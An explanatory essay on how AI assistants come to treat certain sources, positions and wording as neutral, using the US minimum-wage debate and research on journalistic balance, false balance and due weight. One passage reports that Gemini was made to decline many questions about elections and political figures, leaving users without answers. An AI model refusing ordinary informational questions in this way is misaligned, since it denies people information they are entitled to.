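# Which sources and framings AI assistants treat as neutral

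## What a neutral baseline is and how an assistant comes to have one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude reply to what users type by using large language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text. People now ask them about the news, including questions on which voters, parties and experts disagree. When an assistant answers such a question, it relies on certain sources without comment, treats certain positions as the sides of the argument, and uses certain words as the ordinary ones. These sources, positions and words make up its neutral baseline, which is whatever it treats as needing no special label or defence. The baseline is also a default, because users get it unless they ask for something else.

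### The minimum wage from four baselines

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a balanced answer on whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage. The rate has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. A common proposal is $15, which can look moderate, popular or harmful depending on what the assistant compares it with.

Many answers about the minimum wage would start with the two main parties, but the bills in Congress don't fit a simple party split very well. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for a higher minimum wage (Stanton 2026, *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*, Newsweek). Of the 20 states still on the federal rate, 19 voted for Donald Trump in 2024. In June 2026, Choi and Beggin described in The Washington Post a new $25 bill from the Democratic senator Chris Murphy and an existing $17 bill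 with 33 Democratic senators as co-sponsors. The $15 bill, however, came from a Republican, Josh Hawley, and a Democrat, Peter Welch (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation to Increase Federal Minimum Wage*). Judging by the parties' own bills, $15 is now somewhere near the centre, though it was at the left end in 2021, when Democrats were trying to get it into a big economic bill.

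The middle position is different if the baseline is public opinion. Morning Consult, a polling company, found that three in four US adults support a $15 federal minimum wage. *Two-Thirds of Voters Favor a $15 Federal Minimum Wage* (University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 2023) reported a similar majority overall, but less than half of Republicans agreed, and only a lower figure of $12 won majorities in both parties. By these polls, leaving the wage alone is the unusual position. But when the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether it was more important to raise the minimum wage for some workers or to increase the number of entry-level jobs, they split 44% to 43%. An assistant could cite either kind of poll accurately, but the choice would change the user's idea of what the public wants.

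An assistant that takes its baseline on the minimum wage from economists could describe them as unsure or opposed, depending on which survey it uses. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which polls a panel of prominent economists, asked in 2013 whether a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. When the panel later considered $15 by 2020, 26% expected substantially lower low-wage employment, 24% disagreed and the largest group was unsure, according to the Washington Examiner article *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*. But in 2026 the Employment Policies Institute surveyed economists and found that nearly three-quarters opposed $15 and 96% opposed anything over $20, according to the Fox News article *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike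 prices*.

The Washington Stand, in *Survey of Economists Finds Solid Opposition to Huge Minimum Wage Hikes* (2026), called the Institute's 166 respondents unusually balanced because 21% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 23% Libertarians. Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans is one idea of balance, but a group with more Libertarians than Democrats seems unlikely to mirror the American public, and the percentages don't establish that it mirrors the economics profession either.

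The minimum wage question is different in other countries. Denmark and Sweden have no statutory minimum, and unions and employers negotiate pay floors instead. Britain has set its main adult rate by targeting a share of median earnings, with advice from an independent commission. From the perspective of these countries, the American argument over a dollar figure that Congress revisits every decade or two looks unusual, and a balanced answer would probably focus on who should set the wage and by what rule.

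### Sources, range and wording

The example runs together three choices that are worth keeping apart.

One part of a neutral baseline is the choice of which sources count as ordinary evidence. This choice shows in how sources are labelled. Choi and Beggin call the Cato Institute libertarian and the group One Fair Wage left-leaning, but give no adjective to MIT, whose living-wage calculations produced Murphy's $25. Those labels are reasonable, but they make MIT's number read as plain evidence and Cato's objection as the view of a camp. A reader who doubts that anyone can calculate a living wage would have labelled the sources differently. Sources can also be confused because their names are similar. The Employment Policies Institute shares its initials with the Economic Policy Institute, whose *The new Congress can’t tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage* argues the opposite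 case, so "EPI research shows" could introduce either conclusion.

The middle of the debate depends on which positions are chosen as its ends. Halfway between $7.25 and $15 is about $11. If Murphy's $25 is the upper end, halfway is about $16, which is more than the Hawley bill would require. An answer that lists only dollar amounts also leaves out arguments like that of Ryan Bourne, an economist at Cato, who told Choi and Beggin that local policymakers should set the wage because they know local industries better.

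Wording also differs. Murphy's bill is called the Living Wage for All Act, the Economic Policy Institute writes about affordability, and The Washington Stand's headline refers to "huge" hikes. Framing is the choice of words, emphasis and starting assumptions through which a writer describes an issue, and emphasis can affect the reader's impression as much as vocabulary. Choi and Beggin report that nearly half of American workers earn less than $25 an hour and that about 1% earn $7.25 or less. An answer that opens with the 1% makes the issue look small. A slant is a tilt of this kind towards one political side, as judged by some stated method. An answer can have a slant even if its sources are respectable and its range is wide.

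### False balance, due weight, and questions of value

Balance means giving competing positions fair space, but people disagree about what is fair. The simplest rule is to give each position equal space. This leads to false balance when it makes two positions look equally supported although the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The usual remedy is due weight, which gives each position space in proportion to its support.

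Both ideas work best on questions of fact. The effect of a higher minimum wage on employment is a question of fact, however hard it may be to settle, but whether better pay justifies some job losses is a question of value. In 2013 the Chicago panel answered one question of each kind. The economists were split almost evenly on whether a $9 minimum would make jobs harder to find. When they were asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make the policy desirable, 47% said yes, 11% said no and 32% were uncertain. Many evidently favored the increase even though the panel disagreed about its effect on employment.

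An assistant would be about right to give both sides equal space on whether a $9 minimum wage would reduce employment, because experts split evenly on that question. At $25, equal space could well be false balance, if the 96% opposition in the Employment Policies Institute's survey is good evidence. But the economists in that survey said whether they *opposed* a proposal, and opposition combines a forecast with a judgement about whose interests matter most. An assistant that reported the 96% as a finding about job losses would be presenting a value judgement as a fact. It would also be a mistake to present the employment research as "what opponents say", as though it were only an opinion.

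Applying due weight also requires deciding whose support counts, which the principle doesn't settle. About three-quarters of the public favour a $15 minimum wage in Morning Consult's poll, while nearly three-quarters of the economists in the Institute's survey oppose it. Giving each side space in proportion to its support would produce nearly opposite results depending on which group is counted.

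### How an assistant comes to have a baseline

Mostly, nobody chooses an assistant's baseline for the minimum wage in particular. It builds up over several stages, starting with the training text. Developers feed a model an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. If most of that writing treats the minimum wage as a fight between two American parties, the model is likely to answer in those terms. If the text ends before a party changes its position, the model may keep giving the old position unless something later corrects it. Brookings's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* traces the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots partly to this stage, and says that the largest share of training data comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. The claim about shares deserves caution, since the leading companies do not publish the full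 make-up of their training text.

After this stage, a model can continue a text but doesn't yet work well as an assistant. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company has people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. Raters who like calm, two-sided answers will produce an assistant that finds two sides to most questions. If the raters all regard a view as extreme, the assistant will learn to treat it that way too, without anyone having decided that it should. Brookings recommends recruiting raters from a wider range of political, geographic and demographic backgrounds. That would probably help, although a varied group of raters would still follow guidelines written by the company.

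Companies can also use this kind of further training, known as fine-tuning, to move a baseline on purpose. The social media company Gab built a chatbot called Arya to be conservative, and it gave conservative answers to almost every question when the Brookings researchers tested it with two political quizzes. When they repeated the questions, Arya gave differing answers to 42.5% of them.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user writes anything, comes later and is much quicker to change. A company can use it to make the model set out several views on a disputed policy, or search before answering. Companies' written rules on political topics can shape both the system prompt and the rating guidelines. It is often hard to tell from outside which stage caused a change. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to name the biggest threat to Western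 civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is, called the response idiotic and promised a fix. The next day a new version named low birth rates. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's rightward shift, but adding a few lines to a system prompt can change an answer just as fast.

For current events, most assistants also search the web, so the baseline partly depends on what they find. The assistant turns the question into search terms, receives a ranked list of pages, opens some of them and writes its answer from passages it selects. A search for "minimum wage job losses" brings up different pages from a search for "living wage benefits", and the ranking then determines which few of the thousands of pages influence the answer. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies and others block the programs that collect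 pages, so an assistant may be limited to the pages that remain open. For example, Choi and Beggin's article is behind the Washington Post's paywall, but the full text is also on Senator Murphy's website. An assistant that can't open the newspaper's version could read it there and cite the senator's page for a report on the senator's bill.

Research by Brookings suggests that a company can narrow the sources an assistant cites without changing the positions it takes. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on the search service Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but its answers to political quizzes came out left of centre. The researchers acknowledge that such quizzes are a crude measure.

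### What users can see, and how many are looking

A user sees the wording of the answer and, if the assistant searched, usually some links. Some products also display the search terms, and some companies publish their system prompts. The user does not see the training text, the raters' decisions, the ranking of pages, the terms of any licence, or the pages that the assistant tried and failed to open. A missing position is particularly hard to notice because nothing in the answer shows that it was left out. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, would like companies to be clearer about the values they build in, so that people know what they are using.

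Most people who use chatbots for news don't regularly open even the sources they can see. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of people use chatbots for news, but only 4% of all respondents, less than half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that people browsing in March 2025 were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared above the search results. About a third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge how reliable a news source is, which leaves the choice of sources directly to the assistant.

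People who get news from AI chatbots are still a minority, and estimates of their number depend on the question asked. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reported that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never. In the same survey, 63% got news from television at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that weekly use of AI for news had risen from 7% to 10%, with 1% calling it their main source. Press Gazette noted that the Institute's figures showed no rise in the United States or Britain, whereas Pew found a rise in the United States. The Institute asked about weekly use and Pew about general habit, and Pew did its survey two months after the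 Institute had published.

Fewer people use chatbots to look for political information. In October 2025, about two in ten Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans (Shin 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*). Only a third of that group, or roughly 7% of Americans, had been using chatbots in order to find out about politics. A year later, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green 2026) found a similar share, 8%, using them for information about the midterms.

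Many more people see AI answers without having chosen to use an assistant. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 77% of US adults said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often had risen from 45% to 59% in a year. Google turns the summaries off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows a row of original articles instead, but the Reuters Institute found that they were available for searches about the background to the news. A question about the minimum wage is usually a background search.

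## What journalism's reviews and experiments found about balance

News organisations had to decide what a neutral account looks like long before AI companies did, and scholars have studied the results since about the 1970s. An assistant trained on decades of news copy has probably picked up some of the same habits, such as answering a hard question with one quotation from each side.

### How quoting both sides became a routine

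Objectivity was originally a more ambitious idea than balance. Streckfuss (1990) found that the people who promoted objectivity in the 1920s did not believe humans could be objective. They therefore wanted reporters to use the methods of science, so that a biased person could still produce a reliable report.

Newsrooms mostly settled on an easier standard, which two later definitions quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff in *Balance as bias* (2004) describe. The sociologist Herbert Gans wrote that political balance usually meant identifying the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions and presenting "both sides". The political scientist Robert Entman defined balance as giving the legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides roughly equal attention. Neither definition specifies who decides that a spokesperson is legitimate, or how to reduce several positions to two sides.

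In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish edition of a 1972 article, Tuchman explained why reporters keep to the routine of quoting both sides. They work to deadlines, risk libel suits and expect a reprimand if a story goes wrong. Their own news judgment is a weak defence if someone attacks their choice of facts, but they can always show that they followed the procedure. If a senator claims that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in building a certain missile, a reporter can't check this by the evening, but can ring the defence secretary, get a denial and quote both accurately, leaving the reader to work out who is right.

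Tuchman called this a strategic ritual because it protects the reporter whether or not it brings anyone closer to the truth. In the missile story, the people who set the ends of the range are those the reporter considered important enough to call.

### Who sets the ends of the range

Daniel Hallin, a media scholar who studied reporting on the Vietnam War, noticed that journalists apply balance to only part of what they cover. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), he sorted topics into three spheres. The sphere of consensus holds beliefs that journalists assume everyone shares, so they feel no need to quote an opponent. The sphere of legitimate controversy includes the arguments between parties and candidates, which reporters try hard to cover with balance. The sphere of deviance holds people and opinions that journalists think unworthy of a hearing.

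Hallin found that early reports on the Vietnam War mostly took the government's view. Critics of the war got a respectful hearing only after officials and members of Congress had begun to disagree among themselves, so journalists were following politicians in what they treated as legitimate controversy. This reading of the coverage didn't support a belief that Hallin discusses in the interview *The Media and War*, held by many of the war's supporters, that television lost the war by showing its horrors every night until the public gave up.

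The limits of legitimate controversy also differ between countries. In American coverage, having no statutory minimum wage is close to the limit, while in Denmark and Sweden that is the existing system. Vocabulary can also belong to the sphere of consensus. *Fighting Objectivity* (1992) takes up Hallin's analysis, examines newspapers' language during the Persian Gulf War, and argues that objectivity was bound to fall short of its promises. A reporter could balance the arguments for and against an offensive and still treat the military's terms for it as neutral.

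In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett turned a similar idea into a testable hypothesis, proposing that journalists "index" the range of opinions in their coverage to the range they hear in mainstream government debate. Bennett tested it on the New York Times's coverage of Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986, when President Reagan was asking Congress to fund the contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. Two coders read the newspaper's own index summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials and recorded who had voiced an opinion on the policy and whether they were for or against it.

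American officials and government bodies supplied 604 of the 889 opinions in news stories, and Americans outside government supplied 139, or about 15%. Opinion polls came up only 30 times in nearly four years, although Harris polls found that an average of almost 60% of the public opposed Reagan's policy.

The opinion pages followed Congress as well. Bennett divided the period into 17 stretches around the main votes. He compared opposition on those pages with the opposition that the Times's news coverage reported from officials, nearly all in Congress. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the spring of 1986 the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable House members of being soft on communism, and the House gave way and approved military aid. Congressional opposition fell from 19% of all the opinions in the Times to 5%. Opposition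 on the opinion pages dropped to the bottom of its earlier range, even though three regular columnists kept attacking the policy.

The study covers one newspaper and one issue, and Bennett warned that 17 intervals are too few to rely on the statistics. Summaries also omit detail found in full articles. Still, the Times had a liberal reputation and a conservative president to oppose, so one would expect opposition to last there. Bennett also reports asking Tom Brokaw, the NBC news anchor, why his network had dropped the El Salvador story after Congress reached agreement on it. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had gone quiet.

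Bennett thought it was usually reasonable for news coverage to give government officials the most space, in line with an old American belief that government needs some protection from sudden swings in public feeling. He made exceptions for cases in which officials shut out a stable majority of the public or behaved improperly. Indexed coverage of the minimum wage would include the range of positions between the bills in Congress, and the midpoint of that range would have moved when Josh Hawley, a Republican, backed $15. Ryan Bourne's argument that local policymakers should set the wage would easily be included only if a senator took it up.

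In a 2010 essay on the blog PressThink, Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, criticised journalists who place themselves between two polarised camps and treat that position as impartial. He called this "the view from nowhere", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Journalists take this position to win trust and to protect themselves against charges of bias. But if one camp moves, the midpoint moves too, and the journalist moves with it without having learned anything new about the issue. Rosen preferred reporters to say where they are coming from and to earn trust through their reporting.

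These accounts differ over who has the most influence on the range, but in all of them the range does not depend on anyone checking which side is right. That may be tolerable when the argument is about values, but it does more damage when one side has the facts wrong.

### Counting false balance in climate coverage

Climate coverage was a good place to measure the damage done by balance, because scientists had a settled answer to compare it with. Boykoff and Boykoff randomly sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, ran between 1988 and 2002. In that sample, 340 articles dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of those 340, 53% gave that explanation about as much attention as the claim that natural fluctuations alone could account for the rise. Another 35%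 mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed the doubts, and 6% gave only the human explanation. The articles that gave the two views roughly equal attention made up about 28% of the full sample of 636.

In 1988 and 1989 most articles stressed the human contribution, but coverage shifted to balance in 1990. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, published its first report. Newspapers were presenting the science as more divided just as it was becoming firmer. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to the politics around the issue and to a small group of sceptics who had become good at reaching the press. They also note that government officials overtook scientists in those years as reporters' most cited sources, which is what Bennett's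 hypothesis would predict.

Boykoff and Boykoff's second measure is less convincing. Of 367 articles about what to do, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary steps and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because scientists and international agreements had called for immediate, mandatory action. But whether to make emission cuts mandatory depends partly on who should bear the cost and how much risk a country will accept, and climate scientists can't settle that by agreeing on what causes the warming. The blog Inkstain criticised the study's account of how science and policy interact. It also cited Roger Pielke Jr., who had pointed to surveys in which the American public already accepted the scientific consensus. If those surveys were right, balanced coverage had misled fewer people than Boykoff and Boykoff feared.

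False balance about the cause of climate change then became much rarer. *Flogging a dead norm*, a follow-up count, found that American newspapers still diverged significantly from the consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less so in 2005 and 2006, and that British newspapers showed no major divergence. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) reports that the share of American articles that were balanced fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006.

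The largest later count, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* by McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), covered 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that presented a view of the causes of climate change, about 90% reflected the scientific consensus. Another 150, or just under 6%, gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 denied or played down the human role. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers had released climate researchers' emails and sceptics had made a scandal of them.

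The two big counts aren't quite comparable. McAllister and colleagues included editorials and letters, which usually take a side, so their sample would be somewhat less balanced even if reporters had changed nothing. But I doubt this difference could explain a fall from 53% to 6%.

Accuracy also varied widely between newspapers. At Canada's *National Post*, 71% of relevant articles matched the consensus, compared with 97% at the *Toronto Star*, and the three least accurate newspapers were all conservative. McAllister and colleagues want writers to stop describing balanced climate coverage as the norm. Scholars had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem.

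A 2019 study in *Nature Communications* seems to contradict them. Petersen and colleagues searched about 100,000 articles for the names of 386 climate scientists and 386 contrarians, and found that the contrarians appeared more often (DeSmog, *Climate Deniers Receive More Media Attention Than Climate Scientists*, 2019). In 30 well-regarded outlets, contrarians appeared 2,482 times and scientists 2,463 times, according to Big Think. But counting names doesn't separate articles that trust a contrarian from articles that rebut him. Brüggemann and Engesser, who studied 936 articles from five countries in 2011 and 2012, found that journalists still quoted contrarians but usually put the quotation in a context that dismissed it. The name count is good evidence of who gets publicity, but coding whole articles gives better evidence of whether readers get a false picture of the science.

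Much of the public argument has moved from whether humans cause warming to whether particular policies are worth their cost. McAllister and colleagues mention this shift as a reason not to be complacent. It also makes coverage harder to assess, because researchers can't code an article about whether a policy is worth its cost as accurate simply by comparing it with the scientific consensus.

### What balanced articles do to readers

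Counting articles doesn't show whether they mislead readers, so researchers ran experiments, several of which used the supposed link between vaccines and autism as their example. The British doctor Andrew Wakefield had suggested a link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in a 1998 paper, which *The Lancet* later retracted. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the scare grew in Britain in 2001, helped by Tony Blair's refusal to say whether his son had had the vaccine.

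Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read either an article on an unrelated topic or one that gave claims for a link between vaccines and autism, claims against it, or both. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which the balanced article also made readers less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Students' plans are weak evidence about what parents do, but in both experiments the balanced article made readers more likely to think that experts were divided.

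Other experiments had mixed results. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, reviewed an earlier experiment in which adding a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another experiment, reading two conflicting articles made people more uncertain about one topic and less uncertain about a second.

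A fair objection to the vaccine experiments is that a reader who sees one claim on each side, and nothing else, can sensibly guess that experts disagree. Koehler designed a series of studies to address this. Every participant saw a table with the complete count of experts on each side of a question. Some also saw two comments, one from an expert on each side, and were told how Koehler had picked them. The questions were about films, with professional critics as the experts, and about economic issues, with a panel of economists. Participants had to judge how far the experts agreed, and could ignore their own opinions.

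People who saw the two comments were worse at telling questions with a strong consensus from questions without one, even though the table already contained the answer. They perceived less agreement overall, and on the high-consensus economic issues they were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Koehler was testing whether the effect exists and didn't establish its cause. People may fail to discount a comment that an editor chose because it was unusual. Or a pair of opposing comments may make readers picture two camps, which pulls their estimate towards an even split.

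Stating the consensus without a pair of quotations seems to help. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people who read a message about the medical consensus scored 2.15 on belief in a link between vaccines and autism, against 3.07 for 43 people who did not. They also gave higher estimates of scientific agreement, about 90% compared with 84%. Together with Koehler's results, this suggests that an answer that gives the right percentage and then spends one paragraph on each side could mislead readers about what experts think, even if every sentence is true.

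### The BBC's attempts at a rule

The BBC has had to turn these arguments into instructions for its staff. Its charter requires impartial news, and the public funds it through a licence fee, so people who complain about its balance are also questioning whether it deserves the money.

In 2007 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*. The seesaw stood for the old idea of impartiality, which suited disputes between two parties or between employers and unions. The wagon wheel is a cricket diagram whose lines show the many directions in which a batter has hit the ball. On this model, impartiality meant breadth of view. A programme could breach it by leaving a view out, and the impartial position didn't have to be in the centre. The report also recorded that, after a seminar with scientists, the BBC no longer thought the evidence justified giving opponents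 of the climate consensus equal space, although it should still let them be heard.

The wheel addresses Rosen's complaint about the midpoint, but not how much attention an editor should give each view, which was the main difficulty in the Trust's 2011 review of science coverage. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the review, thought well of the BBC's science reporting in general but found that staff applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave fringe opinions more attention than they deserved. The BBC began running workshops for its journalists. In 2014 the Trust, quoted by Koehler, again stressed the importance of identifying "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making it clear to audiences.

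The habit continued after the workshops. In August 2017 the radio programme *Today* interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic, who wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The presenter didn't challenge him, and in 2018 Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, found that the BBC had broken accuracy rules. Later that year the BBC's head of news told staff that they did not need a "denier" to balance a climate debate. Management was still explaining the Jones review's central point seven years after the review, which suggests that a written principle does little to change how producers book guests under time pressure.

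The BBC's current guidelines require "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality that suits the subject, the type of programme and what audiences expect. Journalists should reflect a range of views over time and give each due weight, so a minority view need not get as much space as the prevailing consensus. They don't have to be neutral about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote and the rule of law. In Hallin's terms, the BBC has written down part of its sphere of consensus, which most newsrooms leave unstated.

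The rule did not prevent the worst dispute over the BBC's impartiality in years. In November 2025 *The Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. Prescott had found that an episode of *Panorama* joined two parts of Donald Trump's 6 January 2021 speech, spoken almost an hour apart, so that they sounded like a single call to action. Tim Davie, the director-general, and Deborah Turness, the head of news, resigned within days. The BBC's chair apologised for the edit, and Turness denied that BBC News was institutionally biased.

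The *Panorama* edit misrepresented what a man had said, which is wrong under any theory of balance. Prescott's other charges are harder to judge because they concern which stories editors chose and which perspectives they considered ordinary. He alleged that the BBC's Arabic service had slanted its coverage of the war in Gaza and that specialist reporters had kept critical stories about transgender issues off the air. Earlier in 2025 the Centre for Media Monitoring, a British Muslim group, had accused the BBC of the opposite slant on Gaza, partly because Israeli deaths received far more coverage per person than Palestinian ones. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the BBC was balanced. Only one critic may be correct, or each may be correct about a different part of the output.

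### Weight of evidence and due weight

Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, proposed weight-of-evidence reporting in 2005 as a replacement for equal time. In Koehler's summary, reporters still describe the competing views accurately, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. Brüggemann and Engesser cite interviews in which experienced climate reporters said they already worked this way. NPR, the American public radio network, put a similar instruction into its ethics handbook in 2012, and some AI companies now warn against false balance in their own rules.

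Reporting the weight of expert opinion takes more work than the routine Tuchman described, because someone has to find out what the experts think. On climate, a reporter can consult the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. No such body exists for the minimum wage, and the two surveys of economists with the clearest headline findings support different conclusions. Koehler's experiments also suggest that reporting the weight of opinion may not be enough, since two short quotations distorted participants' judgement even when they had perfect information about it.

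Wikipedia has a more exact rule, and thousands of volunteers argue every day over how to apply it. Under its due-weight policy, an article should represent all significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. In 2003, Jimmy Wales, one of its founders, suggested that an editor should be able to support a view most experts hold from standard reference works, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in the general article, so the article on the Earth doesn't weigh up the flat-Earth theory, which has its own page.

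The policy settles whose support counts in the minimum wage case, which due weight leaves open. Wikipedia's editors should go by published sources and disregard how popular a view is with the public or with themselves. In Morning Consult's poll, three-quarters of Americans favoured a $15 minimum wage. An article could report that opinion as a fact about politics, but not as evidence that a $15 minimum is good economics.

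But under the rule, much of the argument becomes about which sources to count. In 2017 Wikipedia's editors decided that articles should generally not rely on the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, because of its record on accuracy. The climate count partly supports that decision, since the *Mail* and its Sunday edition were among the least accurate titles that McAllister and colleagues studied. But excluding a conservative outlet also reduces the measured prominence of conservative views. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder and now a critic, argues that this has made the encyclopedia's neutrality one-sided, which could be true even if the *Mail*'s record justified the decision. Language models train on Wikipedia, so its editors' judgements about weight probably influence assistants too.

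### When editors close a debate too early

Defenders of old-fashioned balance have a good reply to this. Editors sometimes wrongly judge a debate closed, and that mistake does less harm if they have quoted both views than if they have left out the minority view.

The best-documented recent case concerns the origin of Covid-19. In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Washington Post, in its headline, called this a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. Two days later 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. Many outlets treated the matter as closed, and in February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called the virus man-made.

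In May 2021, eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations for the virus and needed proper investigation. Facebook dropped its ban that month. The Post corrected its article, removed the words "debunked" and "conspiracy theory", and acknowledged that nobody had determined where the virus came from, either when the article was published or since. *The Lancet* later added a disclosure about Peter Daszak, who had helped organise the 2020 statement and whose organisation had funded work at the Wuhan laboratory. None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence, and many virologists still think the virus came from the animal trade.

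Due weight works much better when there is a long record to weigh. A reporter looking for expert opinion in the spring of 2020 would have found the *Lancet* statement, which looked like a consensus, but no one had surveyed the field and the evidence was only a few weeks old. The case for human-caused warming, by contrast, rests on decades of work by separate groups using different methods. A supporter of due weight could fairly argue that the principle was sound and that journalists had misjudged the weight, but this concedes that the principle is hard to apply when the evidence is new.

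Political debates can close too early as well. A few months after opposition to contra aid faded from the New York Times, the public learned that officials had been secretly selling arms to Iran and using the profits to fund the contras while Congress had forbidden it. In 2013 a BBC Trust review by Stuart Prebble found that the broadcaster had been slow to reflect public concern about immigration. Helen Boaden, who became its head of news in 2004, told Prebble that she had found a "deep liberal bias" in its approach to the subject. The BBC's idea of what reasonable people disagreed about excluded views held by a large part of its audience, though few people there would have thought they were closing a debate.

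The vaccine experiments suggest that giving every theory equal time would be a poor remedy. In the Covid case, the word "debunked" covered both the idea that someone had engineered the virus and the idea that a natural virus had escaped by accident. Scientists had early evidence against the first but much less against the second, so applying the word only to the first would have been enough.

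## What the companies' written rules count as balanced

Like an editor, an AI company has to decide when a debate is closed, but it has to decide in advance, in instructions for millions of conversations that its staff will never read. Several companies publish these instructions, which are the closest thing an assistant has to a newspaper's editorial policy. Some were evidently written with false balance in mind.

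### The documents and how binding they are

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, groups the rules under five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar, so the detailed passages on balance that OpenAI wrote in 2025 are probably still a fair guide to what it wants.

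The Model Spec ranks its rules. Only OpenAI can change root-level rules, while a user can override a user-level rule by saying so, and hints from the context are enough to override a guideline. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" at user level, along with the rule that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, so objectivity about politics is a default that any user can switch off.

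Anthropic's main document for its Claude models is *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026. The company calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and addresses it mainly to Claude itself. The constitution explains reasons and describes a character more than it lists rules, a contrast with OpenAI that Mowshowitz thinks has grown. Anthropic also publishes the more specific system prompts for its consumer apps.

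xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its guidance on balance amounts to a few lines. Google and Meta have stated even less. Google's description of its Gemini app promises a balanced presentation of several points of view on topics of public debate, unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024 Google also made Gemini decline many questions about elections and political figures, which avoids choosing a middle but leaves the user without an answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to understand and express "both sides" of a contentious issue, the same phrase Herbert Gans had used to describe newsroom habits decades earlier.

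### Which questions count as open

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines contested topics as those with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, or with mixed evidence. The model should describe the significant views and give more attention to those better supported by evidence. On moral questions, it should generally stay neutral and explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural differences. The exceptions are clear-cut wrongs and grave human rights violations, which the model should plainly call wrong.

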